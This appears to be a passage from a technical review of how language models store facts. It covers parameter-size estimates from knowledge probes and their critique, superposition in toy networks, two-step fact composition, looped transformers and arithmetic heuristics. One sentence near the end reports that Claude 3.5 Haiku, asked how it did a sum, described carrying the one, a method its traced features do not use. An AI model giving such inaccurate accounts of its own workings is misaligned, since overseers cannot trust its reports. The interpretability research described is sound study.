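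The questions about researchers also ask for a paper, system, institution or co-author, so that a model can't get full marks by guessing a popular field. After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li fitted a line to 93 open models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.159\,\log_{10}(N) + 0.242$$

N is the number of weights in billions, and each tenfold increase in N adds about 16 percentage points of accuracy. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). Li uses the same line to estimate a model's size from its accuracy. A score of 70% gives about 760 billion weights, with a 90% band from about 240 billion to 2.4 trillion, roughly a factor of three either way. The band is wide because 5 more points of accuracy double the estimate.

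Some of this regularity comes from how Li built the test. The first five landmarks range from 0.5 billion to about 1 trillion weights, and by design each answers one more tier than the one before. Four extra tiers out of seven add 57 points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, which is very close to the fitted slope. The slope is therefore weak evidence. The small scatter around the line is better evidence, because most of the 93 models were not used to sort the questions.

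The questions are also only a sample. At 9 bits each, all 1,400 answers would fit into less than 2 kilobytes, so a high score does not by itself prove that a model is large. The estimate assumes that a model that has stored half of the sampled facts in a tier has also stored about half of the similar facts outside the sample.

Of the 93 models, 41 are mixture-of-experts models. Their total number of weights predicted their scores better (R² = 0.67) than the number active for each token (R² = 0.41), as expected if the experts serve as storage.

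### How often a fact must recur

Li also found that, for 78 questions with data on page views, the share of models that knew the answer rose with the number of views of the English Wikipedia article (a correlation of 0.77). But fame helped much more with names than with years. For subjects with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, the models got 73% of questions about names right and 47% of questions about years. For subjects in five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%.

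Li's explanation is that a famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them give the year it opened. The models knew the founding years of journals about 20 points more often than the journals' prominence would predict, and those of towns 31 points less often. Journals repeatedly appear next to dates in citations, whereas a town's founding date is usually in just one section of its Wikipedia article.

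This supports steps 2 and 3 at the level of individual facts rather than whole documents. A fact seems to need its own repetitions, and the fame of its subject seems to help little. The evidence is indirect because Li did not count mentions in any training set, but it agrees with the Hubble experiments, in which Wei and colleagues controlled the number of copies.

Real models store far fewer facts than the upper bound allows because most facts appear too rarely in the corpus for one pass of training to fix them in the weights, and because models also use their weights for other things. By the 2-bit rule, the 7.6-billion-weight model has room for hundreds of millions of founding years, but it failed the tier 3 questions.

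### Criticism of the estimates

The first version of the paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion weights, and the figure spread quickly on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis with Li's code in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems.

The first was the scoring. Li took off a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could get a negative score on a hard tier. According to the paper, these negative scores counted, but the code replaced them with zero. This helped small models most because they guess more often than large ones. Sturb and LawrenceC report that removing the replacement lowered the scores of models under 1 billion weights from about 0.05 to −0.39, but those of models over 500 billion only from 0.57 to 0.51. The replacement made the line relating score to size flatter, and a flatter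 line gives larger estimates of size from score.

The second problem was that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or wrong, by Sturb and LawrenceC's count. These included a quarter of the questions about researchers, mostly because several researchers share a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC did not consider that figure reliable either, and took the drop as a sign that the method is too sensitive to such choices.

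Li largely agreed. In a reply under the post, Li wrote that an AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code, dataset and website in about four days, with no review before publication, and that no single estimate was honest given the spread. The revised paper no longer takes off points for wrong answers, which makes the replacement irrelevant, and gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion weights. The new rule probably makes the estimates for cautious models too low, because a model that declines to answer now scores the same as one that doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of tier 5 questions and scored 21.5 points below its predecessor, which had refused 15%.

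The comparison between total and active weights is also weaker than the R² values suggest. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that most mixture-of-experts models have between about 10 and 40 billion active weights, a range narrow enough to lower R² by itself. In the first version, the typical error in predicting a model's size was 1.49-fold from total weights and 1.69-fold from active weights, a much smaller gap than the one in R².

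### Skill per parameter has risen, but recall has not

The result that matters most for compression does not depend on the size of any secret model. Researchers had proposed a "Densing Law" from a study of 29 open models, in which the capability that a model packs into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months. To test whether this holds for rare facts, Li added release dates to the fit, using 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026:

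$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10}(N) + \beta_2 \times \text{months}$$

In this fit β₁ is 0.149. If the Densing Law applied, each month would raise the score as much as multiplying the model's size by 2 to the power 1/3.5, so β₂ would be 0.149 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.3 points a month. The measured value was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Over a similar period, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They gained 0.03 on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, though Li had scores for only ten models.

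Sturb and LawrenceC tried several ways to overturn this result, and none worked. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the landmarks, and scored the answers with and without replacing negative scores. In every case, recall changed by no more than 0.4 points a month in either direction. They object only to Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, which was never meant to cover factual recall.

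Growing caution in newer models probably does not explain the flat trend, because recall was flat under both the original scoring, which rated a refusal above a wrong answer, and the revised scoring, which does not.

Li concludes that skills such as reasoning can be compressed into fewer parameters but facts cannot. The flat trend fits the claim about facts well. The claim about reasoning is less certain. The scores on other benchmarks come from the developers, who may have trained on similar questions, and newer models also differ in the amount and quality of their training data. A model can become better at reasoning without using fewer weights for it.

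Li's own account, which divides the weights into shares for facts, skills and language, raises a further difficulty. If models were full and newer ones needed far fewer weights for the same skills, the freed weights should have held more facts and recall at a given size should have risen, but it barely did. Perhaps skills never took up much room, or developers used the freed weights for new skills. Or something other than capacity may limit the recall of rare facts, which would fit the short codes that Qiu and colleagues found for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

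### When many facts share too few bits

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, worked out what happens to facts that a model has seen but has no room to store exactly. In their setting there are N possible questions, each with one of K answers chosen at random. A learner sees the answers to M of them and keeps B bits. Its error over all the questions is at least

$$f\,\delta^{*}(r) + (1-f)\,\frac{K-1}{K}, \qquad f=\frac{M}{N},\quad r=\frac{B}{M}$$

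Here f is the share of the questions that the learner has seen, and the second term is the error from guessing at the rest. In the first, δ\*(r) is the lowest possible error on the facts it has seen when it has r bits for each. Storing a fact with error rate D takes

$$R_K(D) = \log_2 K - h_2(D) - D\log_2(K-1)$$

bits, where h₂(D) is the information in a yes-or-no event of probability D. For one of 500 years, this gives 9 bits with no errors and about 7.6 bits if one year in ten may be wrong.

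Suppose each fact has ten equally likely answers and the learner can keep 160 bits. An exact answer takes 3.32 bits, so it can store 48 facts perfectly. If it has seen 500 facts, stores 48 and guesses the rest, it gets about 93 right. If it instead spreads the 160 bits over all 500 in the best possible way, its error rate is 65% and it gets about 173 right. It therefore does better by storing all the facts imprecisely than by storing a few exactly. The shortage of space makes the learner confuse facts with one another, but it doesn't produce a general rule, because these facts don't follow one.

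If each stored fact answers c different questions, the M facts cover c times as many questions for the same number of bits. Wang and colleagues tested this by training existing language models on random pairings of invented names with digits. In one condition every question had its own answer, and in the other each base fact determined the answers to ten questions. Guessing gives an error rate of 90%.

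| Questions | Error, all answers independent | Base facts, when each settles ten questions | Error, ten questions per base fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.4% | 52 | 2.6% |
| 2,048 | 8.3% | 205 | 3.5% |
| 8,192 | 44.7% | 820 | 9.1% |
| 28,672 | 86.6% | 2,868 | 56.3% |

Structure clearly helped, but less than the theory allows. If the models had stored only the 2,868 base facts and derived everything else, the task should have been about as hard as learning 2,868 independent facts, for which the error would lie between 8.3% and 44.7%. The models' error was 56.3%. They may have stored some of the derived answers separately, or applied the derivations unreliably.

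The experiment does not test the bound. Wang and colleagues trained only adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. On 8,192 facts, an 8-billion-weight model's error fell from 70% to 11% as they enlarged the adapter 16-fold. But even the smallest adapter had about 3 million weights, and 8,192 random digits hold only about 27,000 bits, so the adapters failed far below the capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training, which probably explains more of the error than a lack of capacity does.

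Error also depended on how the question was worded. After a 32-billion-weight model had trained on 2,048 facts, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 5% on direct questions, 20% on paraphrased questions and 24% when they rephrased the relation. So a model can store a fact in a form that it cannot always use. Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, report that their models could use stored knowledge flexibly, and the Hubble models' memory of paraphrased biographies also suggests this.

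Even perfect use of structure would raise, but not remove, the limit on how many questions a model can answer. If the answers to ten questions follow from one base fact, a model can answer up to ten times as many questions before it runs out of capacity, but it still needs the full number of bits to store each base fact.

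## Small networks that store more features than they have neurons

In the calculation by Wang and colleagues, a learner short of space did best by keeping every fact imprecisely. Neural networks can treat the properties of their input, called features, in a similar way. One feature of a text might be that it is in French, and another that it mentions a dog. A layer with 100 neurons, each of which computes one number, can represent 100 features if each feature has its own neuron. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

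Superposition is the main alternative to step 4. A network with too little room for its features might find a rule that covers many of them, or it might keep them separate and pack them more tightly.

### A network that has to choose

One can picture a layer's output as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and a feature as a direction in that space. No more directions can be at right angles to one another than the space has dimensions, so any further features have to overlap with others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to see when training produces this overlap. The network receives the values of n features, squeezes them into m numbers, and tries to recover the original values:

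$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of W holds m weights that give one feature's direction. To read a feature back, the network measures how far h extends along that feature's direction and adds a bias b. ReLU, a common activation function, then replaces negative results with zero. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

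In one experiment, a network had five dimensions to represent 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When all the features were always active, the network stored only the five most important. A version without the ReLU did the same no matter how rare the features were. With the ReLU, the network stored more features as they became rarer, and the less important ones began to overlap first.

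### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues trained the network with two dimensions on five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the five directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.31 for neighbouring corners, which are 72 degrees apart, and −0.81 for the others, which are 144 degrees apart. The table shows what a network with this pentagon would output if every direction had length 1 and there were no bias. The ReLU has already set the negative values to zero.

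| Features active, each with value 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

Superposition causes these errors, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. When a single feature is active, the ReLU removes the overlaps of −0.81 but leaves those of 0.31. A negative bias can remove those as well. If the squared length of each direction is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the network outputs 1 for a feature with value 1 and 0 for its neighbours, but only 0.28 for a feature with value 0.5. Training produced a compromise, with a small negative bias and slightly longer directions.

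The last row of the table is the worst case. Features 1 and 3 are active, but the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is inactive. Features are seldom active together if each one is rare. If each is active on 5% of inputs, exactly one is active on 20% of inputs and two or more on only 2%. If each is active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon gives wrong readings most of the time. With rare features, the network's loss is lower if it reads five features with occasional errors than if it reads two perfectly and ignores three.

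Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, and varied how rare the features were and how important the second one was. Depending on these settings, the network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions, and the change from one arrangement to another was abrupt. When the features point in opposite directions, the network can recover either one well when it occurs alone, but equal values cancel when both occur together.

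Features that always occur together behave differently. In another experiment, six features came in three such pairs. When the pairs were rare, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. When the pairs were more common, each pair gradually collapsed into a single direction that stored the sum of its two values. If the values are 0.9 and 0.1, a network that has only the sum will reconstruct both as 0.5. Lack of room does merge features here, but the network saves space by losing the difference between the two values, and it has learned no rule that could restore it.

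Many features of real text are probably very rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. If language models behave like the toy networks, features like these are the best candidates for superposition. But Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of what they found applies to real networks.

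### From stored examples to stored features

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on an unlimited supply of fresh data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) instead trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of examples, going through the whole set 50,000 times. The data had 10,000 features, each active in about one example in 1,000, so a typical example had about ten active features. The network had only two dimensions for storing the features.

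With few training examples, the feature directions looked scattered, but the points representing the examples were evenly spaced around a circle. The network had stored each example as a feature. Whole examples are ideal for superposition because two of them never occur at once, so the collisions in the last two rows of the table cannot happen. With many examples, the network instead stored five real features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995.

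Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, the networks followed neither pattern clearly, and the loss on new examples rose before it fell again, the same double descent that Morris and colleagues saw in language models. The rise was tiny, with a loss of about 1.01 in this range, while a network that always output zero would score exactly 1. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment for a comment published with the paper and found the same stages, but in his runs the middle one lasted from about 100 to 20,000 examples, and the loss reached 5,000. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference.

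This network was far too small for its 10,000 features at every dataset size, so a shortage of room alone cannot explain why it stored examples in one case and features in the other. A more specific explanation is that storing examples becomes too difficult. By the same arithmetic as for the pentagon, if T examples are to sit around a circle without interfering, the squared length of their directions must be

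$$\frac{1}{1-\cos(360^\circ/T)}$$

This is 1.45 for 5 examples, about 46 for 30, and about 500 for 100. The weights must grow and become more precise, and weight decay works against large weights. If that opposition were what ended memorization, stronger weight decay should make the network switch to features at a smaller dataset size.

Jermyn found that changing the weight decay did not move the switch to learning features, but changing how often each feature occurred did. Networks learned the features once the dataset contained each of them roughly ten times, which takes about 10,000 examples if each feature appears in one example in 1,000. The pattern was less clean in networks with more than two dimensions. Still, this is evidence that step 3 can happen without the shortage, and that the network stores features because they recur, while its limited room determines how many it can keep.

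Jermyn also repeated individual examples within a large dataset. With 30,000 examples, one that appeared five times took the place of one of the five features. Two or three copies had no visible effect. A rough calculation shows why the number of copies matters. Suppose there are N features, each active with probability 1 − S and with typical size A. Learning one feature reduces the total loss over T examples by about AT(1 − S). Memorizing an example that appears R times reduces it by about RNA(1 − S), because the example contains about N(1 − S) active features. Memorizing is the better choice when

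$$R > \frac{T}{N}$$

up to a constant factor. The number of copies a network needs before it memorizes an example should therefore grow in proportion to the dataset. The experiments fitted this in larger datasets, with a threshold of about 0.4 × T/N, while in smaller ones the network needed more copies than T/N. The larger Hubble model showed a similar pattern, as it remembered text with the same number of copies less well in the larger corpus.

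### Where memorization ends

Repetition also makes memorization hard to define. One test is to remove a document from the training set and measure how much worse the model then predicts it, much as Ghosh and colleagues do with strings. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 copies of a software licence, each with one word changed. Removing one copy barely affects the model's predictions, because the other 999 are nearly identical. By this test, the model has memorized none of the copies, even though it can recite the licence.

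Removing every document that contains the licence's opening sentence would make a large difference. One could widen the rule to all software licences and then to all legal text, but the test would then measure what the model has learned about legal language, which most people would call generalization. There is no obvious place to draw a line between the two. A workable definition is that a model has memorized something if a very simple rule, such as a match on one sentence, picks out a small set of documents whose removal ruins the model's predictions for those documents. The set has to be small because removing every document that contains the word "the" would ruin almost any model.

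A licence that recurs this often is worth storing, but the feature that recognizes it may respond only to that exact wording. So a network can generalize in the statistical sense, by predicting a common text whenever it appears, using a mechanism that works only for that text.

### Measuring superposition in trained networks

Researchers can count the features in toy networks because they chose the features themselves. In a trained network nobody knows them in advance. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If pᵢ is the share of the total activity that belongs to direction i, and N is the number of neurons in the layer, then

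$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

F is the number of effective features. If 50 directions have equal shares and the rest have none, F is 50. When ψ is above 1, the layer represents more features than it could without interference. For the pentagon, ψ is 2.5. On 100 toy networks, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. But it gives little weight to directions that are seldom active, so it may miss much of the superposition of very rare features.

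By this measure, networks don't use superposition for some algorithms. Bereska and colleagues studied small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, and squeezed the networks' activity into fewer and fewer dimensions. The networks used about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. Once the number of dimensions fell to that level, further squeezing reduced the number of features too, and eventually the networks failed. They never packed more than one effective feature into each dimension. Bereska and colleagues think this is because these tasks use the same features on nearly every input, so interference would be constant. If so, a network can overlap rare facts but needs separate dimensions for an algorithm it uses all the time.

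Bereska and colleagues also tracked a network that learned addition modulo 53. The number of effective features dropped sharply when the network began to generalize, as expected if a compact rule had replaced a table of stored answers. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, an early feed-forward layer had far more effective features than neurons. The paper gives two counts, about 10,000 and 5,600, or about 20 and 11 features per neuron. The count also depends on how one trains the autoencoder, so they recommend using it for comparisons and not as an absolute number.

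In their main experiment, Bereska and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to fool a network. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, such attacks had become more than three times as effective once superposition formed, so training on them should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that the effect depends on how much room the network has for its task. Wide networks on easy tasks developed up to twice as many effective features, which they call the abundance regime. Narrow networks or harder tasks led to up to 60% fewer, which they call the scarcity regime. Under this kind of training, then, a network short of room can drop some features instead of packing them more tightly.

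Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, list scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models grow, among the things researchers have tried to explain with superposition. Simple geometry suggests how such an explanation could work. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling a layer's width halves the interference between the same number of features. A larger model could then predict better just because its features interfere less with one another. To the extent that this happens, a falling loss is not evidence that the model has learned more shared mechanisms.

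### Computing with shared neurons

The networks described so far mostly store features and read them back, but a layer in a language model also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. Shi and colleagues note that, for some families of yes-or-no tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle 20 inputs exactly. When nonzero inputs were rare enough, each neuron responded to several of them, and the network approximated the absolute values of more than 40 inputs.

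A later toy model by Braun and colleagues seemed to go further by computing the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with 50 neurons. A simple solution would compute 50 of them exactly and ignore the rest. Ignoring an input adds an average error of 1/6 when that input is active, so ignoring half of them gives a loss of 0.083 per input. Braun's network had a lower loss than this when inputs were rarely active.

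Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the improvement came from somewhere else. The model places the 100 inputs in a 1,000-dimensional space as random directions, and a shortcut copies them straight to the output. The directions are not quite at right angles, so a little of every input leaks into the outputs for the others. Training then rewards the 50 neurons for correcting the leaks as well as for computing the ReLUs:

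$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

When Bhagat and colleagues set M, the matrix that describes the leaks, to zero, the network did no better than the simple solution on rare inputs. As they made M larger, the network's advantage grew, up to a point. When they removed the leaks from a network trained with them and continued training, its loss went straight back to that of the simple solution. They could not fully explain how the network used the leaks, because a hand-built network based on M alone reproduced the pattern but did not reach the same loss.

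In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the shortcut and changed the loss in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. (Heimersheim also worked on the paper by Bhagat and colleagues.) With the usual squared error, their network of 50 neurons still learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the others. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily. For example, one error of 0.8 and sixteen errors of 0.2 have the same total squared error, 0.64. With fourth powers, the one large error counts for 0.41 and the sixteen small ones together for 0.026. Training on the fourth power therefore favours a network that gets every function slightly wrong over one that ignores half of them.

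The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than the simple solution's. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got similar results with the other powers above 2 that they tried. Each input strongly activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 inputs. The output layer identified an input by which neurons were active. When they moved the activity produced by one input onto the neurons belonging to another, the network's strongest output was always the one for the other input. The outputs were about 19% too small, because shrinking every output also reduces the leakage into the outputs for inactive inputs.

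The two papers' results agree for networks trained on squared error. Together they suggest that a network can compute in superposition, but that whether training finds such a solution depends on the loss. Neither paper tested cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on.

### What overlapping features save

Each input activated its own pattern among the 50 neurons, and it hardly mattered which neurons each input used. A hand-designed set of patterns, chosen only to have little overlap, worked as well as the learned ones when both were reduced to the same three adjustable numbers. The inputs shared neurons, but the patterns did not reflect any relationship between the inputs, even though the network computed the same function for all of them.

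Superposition therefore reduces the room each feature takes without merging what the features do. It is closer to a table with narrower columns than to a rule, because each additional feature still needs its own direction and interferes somewhat with the others. Superposition also cannot increase how many bits the weights can hold. The few bits per parameter that transformers store on random strings presumably already include any overlap that training produced.

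A rule would also work for cases outside the training data. Learning 100 patterns does not give the network a pattern for a 101st input.

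## Family trees, two-step facts and arithmetic: one mechanism for many cases

The other way to save space is to reuse one computation for many cases. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Hinton looked for such reuse in a network small enough to inspect weight by weight.

### Two families with the same shape

Hinton drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Given a person and one of 12 relationships, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to name everyone who fits. Hinton trained the network for 1,500 epochs on 100 of the 104 questions that have an answer and kept the other four for testing.

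Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed that two people were alike. The network first represented the person with only six units and the relationship with another six, then combined the two. After training, one of the six person units separated the English from the Italians, and most of the others ignored nationality. A second unit encoded the person's generation and a third the branch of the family, although the training examples mentioned neither. No unit encoded the person's sex, probably because it never affected the answer.

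These features let the network use the same computation for many facts. Hinton gives the example of a unit that is active when the person is old and the relationship links people of the same age, such as "husband". The unit then makes old people more likely answers, whoever the question is about. Since English people and their Italian counterparts had nearly the same pattern of activity, whatever the network learned from one family also applied to the other.

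Hinton trained the network twice from different starting weights. It got all four test questions right in one run and three in the other. Simple association would have done badly, because in training the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the right one. Still, eight answers are a small sample. Paccanaro and Hinton later reported that a new method generalized better on family relationships than any published before it.

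It is unclear whether a shortage of room produced these features. Picking one of 24 people takes about 4.6 bits, so the 100 training answers hold about 460 bits. The network's 576 connections between layers could store about 2,074 bits at 3.6 bits per weight, but only about 452 at 0.785, the lowest estimate. The narrow layer did not force the network to find features, because six on-off units can form 64 patterns, enough to give each of the 24 people an arbitrary one. Hinton also used weight decay and trained for 1,500 epochs rather than one.

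### Facts that a layered model stores twice

A rule can also combine facts. If a model has stored that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it can work out when Barack's wife was born without storing a third fact. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether transformers learn to do this without writing out the middle step. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each 20 random relations to other entities, making 40,000 single facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and some of the two-step facts that follow from them.

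When the training set had 7.2 two-step facts for each single fact, the model fitted it after about 14,000 steps (some 23 epochs). Until then, its accuracy on unseen two-step facts had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy kept rising and became nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps, a delay known as grokking. With 18 two-step facts for each single fact, the delay disappeared, and the model reached 96.7% on unseen facts before it had finished fitting the training set.

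The number of entries to store may explain why the ratio matters. A model that memorizes everything needs about 314,000 entries at the lower ratio and 724,000 at the higher one, while a model that joins facts needs at most 80,000 at either ratio. But the model had plenty of room to memorize. Eight layers of this width have about 57 million weights, and 314,000 answers of 11 bits each would fill only about 3% of them at 2 bits per weight. Wang and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay and to a tendency of gradient descent to favour efficient solutions. Stronger weight decay did make the model generalize sooner, which a penalty on the weights could explain but a fixed limit on storage could not.

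To find out how the model joined facts, the researchers replaced the activity at one point in the network with activity from a run on a different question, and checked whether the answer changed. In the trained model, the layers up to the fifth look up the first fact and produce the middle entity (Michelle, in the example), and the layers above look up the second fact. A transformer runs through its layers once, in order, so the upper layers cannot go back to the facts stored in the lower ones and need their own copy of them.

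Training creates that copy only for facts that serve as the second step in some training example. Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the single facts out of all the two-step examples. On questions that join two of these facts, the model still scored zero after 2 million training steps (over 3,000 epochs). The lower layers found the right middle entity, but the upper layers had not stored the fact needed for the second step. So the model had learned a mechanism that it applied to hundreds of thousands of combinations, but that mechanism still needed a second copy of the facts.

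Comparing two people's ages also takes two facts, but neither depends on the other, so the lower layers can look up both at once. On this task, the model stored each fact once and correctly compared entities whose values appeared in training only as single facts, not in comparisons.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version in which the last four layers used the same weights as the first four. Both steps could then use the same stored copy of each fact, and the model learned to join the held-out facts, though much more slowly than the others. Making the ordinary model larger sped up training but did not change which questions it could answer.

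A harder version of the comparison task shows how much storage a shared mechanism can save. Wang and colleagues left out 2,000 of the 20,000 single facts, each of which gives an entity one of 20 possible values, and instead supplied about 108,000 comparisons between entities with a given value and entities with a missing one. Storing the results of those comparisons one by one takes about 130,000 bits. Storing the 2,000 missing values takes only about 8,600 bits, and all the comparisons can be worked out from them and the given values. The model worked out most of the missing values, although it was never trained to state them, and got 99.3% of the test questions right.

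Large language models seem to work out some answers in steps and recall them directly at the same time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced the model's neurons with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret, followed how each feature influenced the next, and then tested the result by changing features in the original model. One path led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and another led directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that keeps both paths uses capacity to store the memorized answer as well as the rule.

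### Reuse by design

If a model benefits from using the same weights at several depths, engineers can build that reuse into its design. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times, which adds processing steps without adding weights. In *Hyperloop Transformers*, Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026) split a model into a beginning, a middle and an end, and ran the middle three times. Their smallest design has 8 layers of weights and does 16 layers of processing. They also gave the model several parallel streams for carrying information between loops, with a small set of weights specific to each loop.

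The table shows their results in perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 12 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Weights | After 12.5 billion tokens | After 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 238.0 million | 14.65 | 12.15 |
| Plain looped transformer | 135.5 million | 14.85 | 12.56 |
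| Hyperloop transformer | 135.7 million | 14.40 | 12.19 |

After training on 100 billion tokens, the Hyperloop model, with 43% fewer weights, needed only about 0.005 more bits per token than the ordinary one. It had then trained on about 740 tokens per parameter. So a repeated block could do the work of a large part of an ordinary transformer's weights.

However, the ordinary model's extra weights became more useful as training went on. The Hyperloop model was ahead of it after 12.5 billion tokens and slightly behind after 100 billion, and the plain looped model's disadvantage doubled. We would expect this if the ordinary model used its extra weights for things that take a lot of text to learn, such as rare facts. Zeitoun and colleagues did not test what the extra weights stored, and the differences are small enough that repeating the runs might change them.

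Other results agree with this. *Loop-μP* (2026) cites earlier work in which looping part of a model improved the loss at a fixed number of weights, and notes that looped models are harder to train. The record entry in the Parameter Golf contest also repeated some of its layers. But a loop guarantees only that each pass uses the same weights. The activity entering the block differs on each pass, so the weights could do one job on the first pass and another on the third.

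### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic should be a good case for step 4, because a short rule covers an unlimited number of cases and text contains many sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the rule in four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =", but did not find it.

Nikankin and colleagues first located the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. Attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and the feed-forward layers in the second half of the model build up the answer. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to get the arithmetic right. The researchers then recorded how each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and matched 91% of the neurons to simple patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between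 150 and 180, and others respond when a number is even, when the result has a certain remainder, or when the two numbers are equal.

Several heuristics together can give an answer that no single one can. Suppose one heuristic limits the result of 226 − 68 to the 31 numbers from 150 to 180. A second limits it to numbers ending in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third limits it to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which leaves only 158. In the real model, each neuron adds a little to the scores of certain answers, and the answer with the highest total becomes the output.

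When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit that type's pattern, and by less on other problems. The loss was only partial because several types contribute to each answer. When the model got a sum wrong, applicable heuristics were present but gave the right answer slightly too little support.

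They also examined Pythia-6.9B at points along its training run, starting when it first did arithmetic well. The model already relied on heuristics at that stage and gradually built up the final set. Switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every point. So Pythia never went through the change seen in modular division, where a compact rule replaced memorized answers late in training.

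### How heuristics shorten the table

A bag of heuristics is much smaller than the table of answers it replaces. The neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 narrows down the answer for about 26,000 different subtractions of numbers up to 1,000, whereas a table would need a separate entry for each.

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple example of the same saving in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses features that amount to a memorized table of one-digit sums to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Of the numbers near 92, only 95 ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, which the traced features do not do, so a model's explanation of its method is poor evidence about that method.

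Suppose the rough path rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 5 and looks up the sum of the rounded numbers in a table. Each rounding is off by at most 2, so the estimate is off by at most 4. That leaves nine consecutive candidates for the sum, each with a different last digit.

| Way of storing the answers | Sums of numbers up to 99 | Sums of numbers up to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| A table of every sum | 76,000 bits | 11 million bits |
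| Last digits and a rough total | 2,700 bits | 350,000 bits |
| Adding digit by digit | 330 bits and a procedure for carrying | The same |

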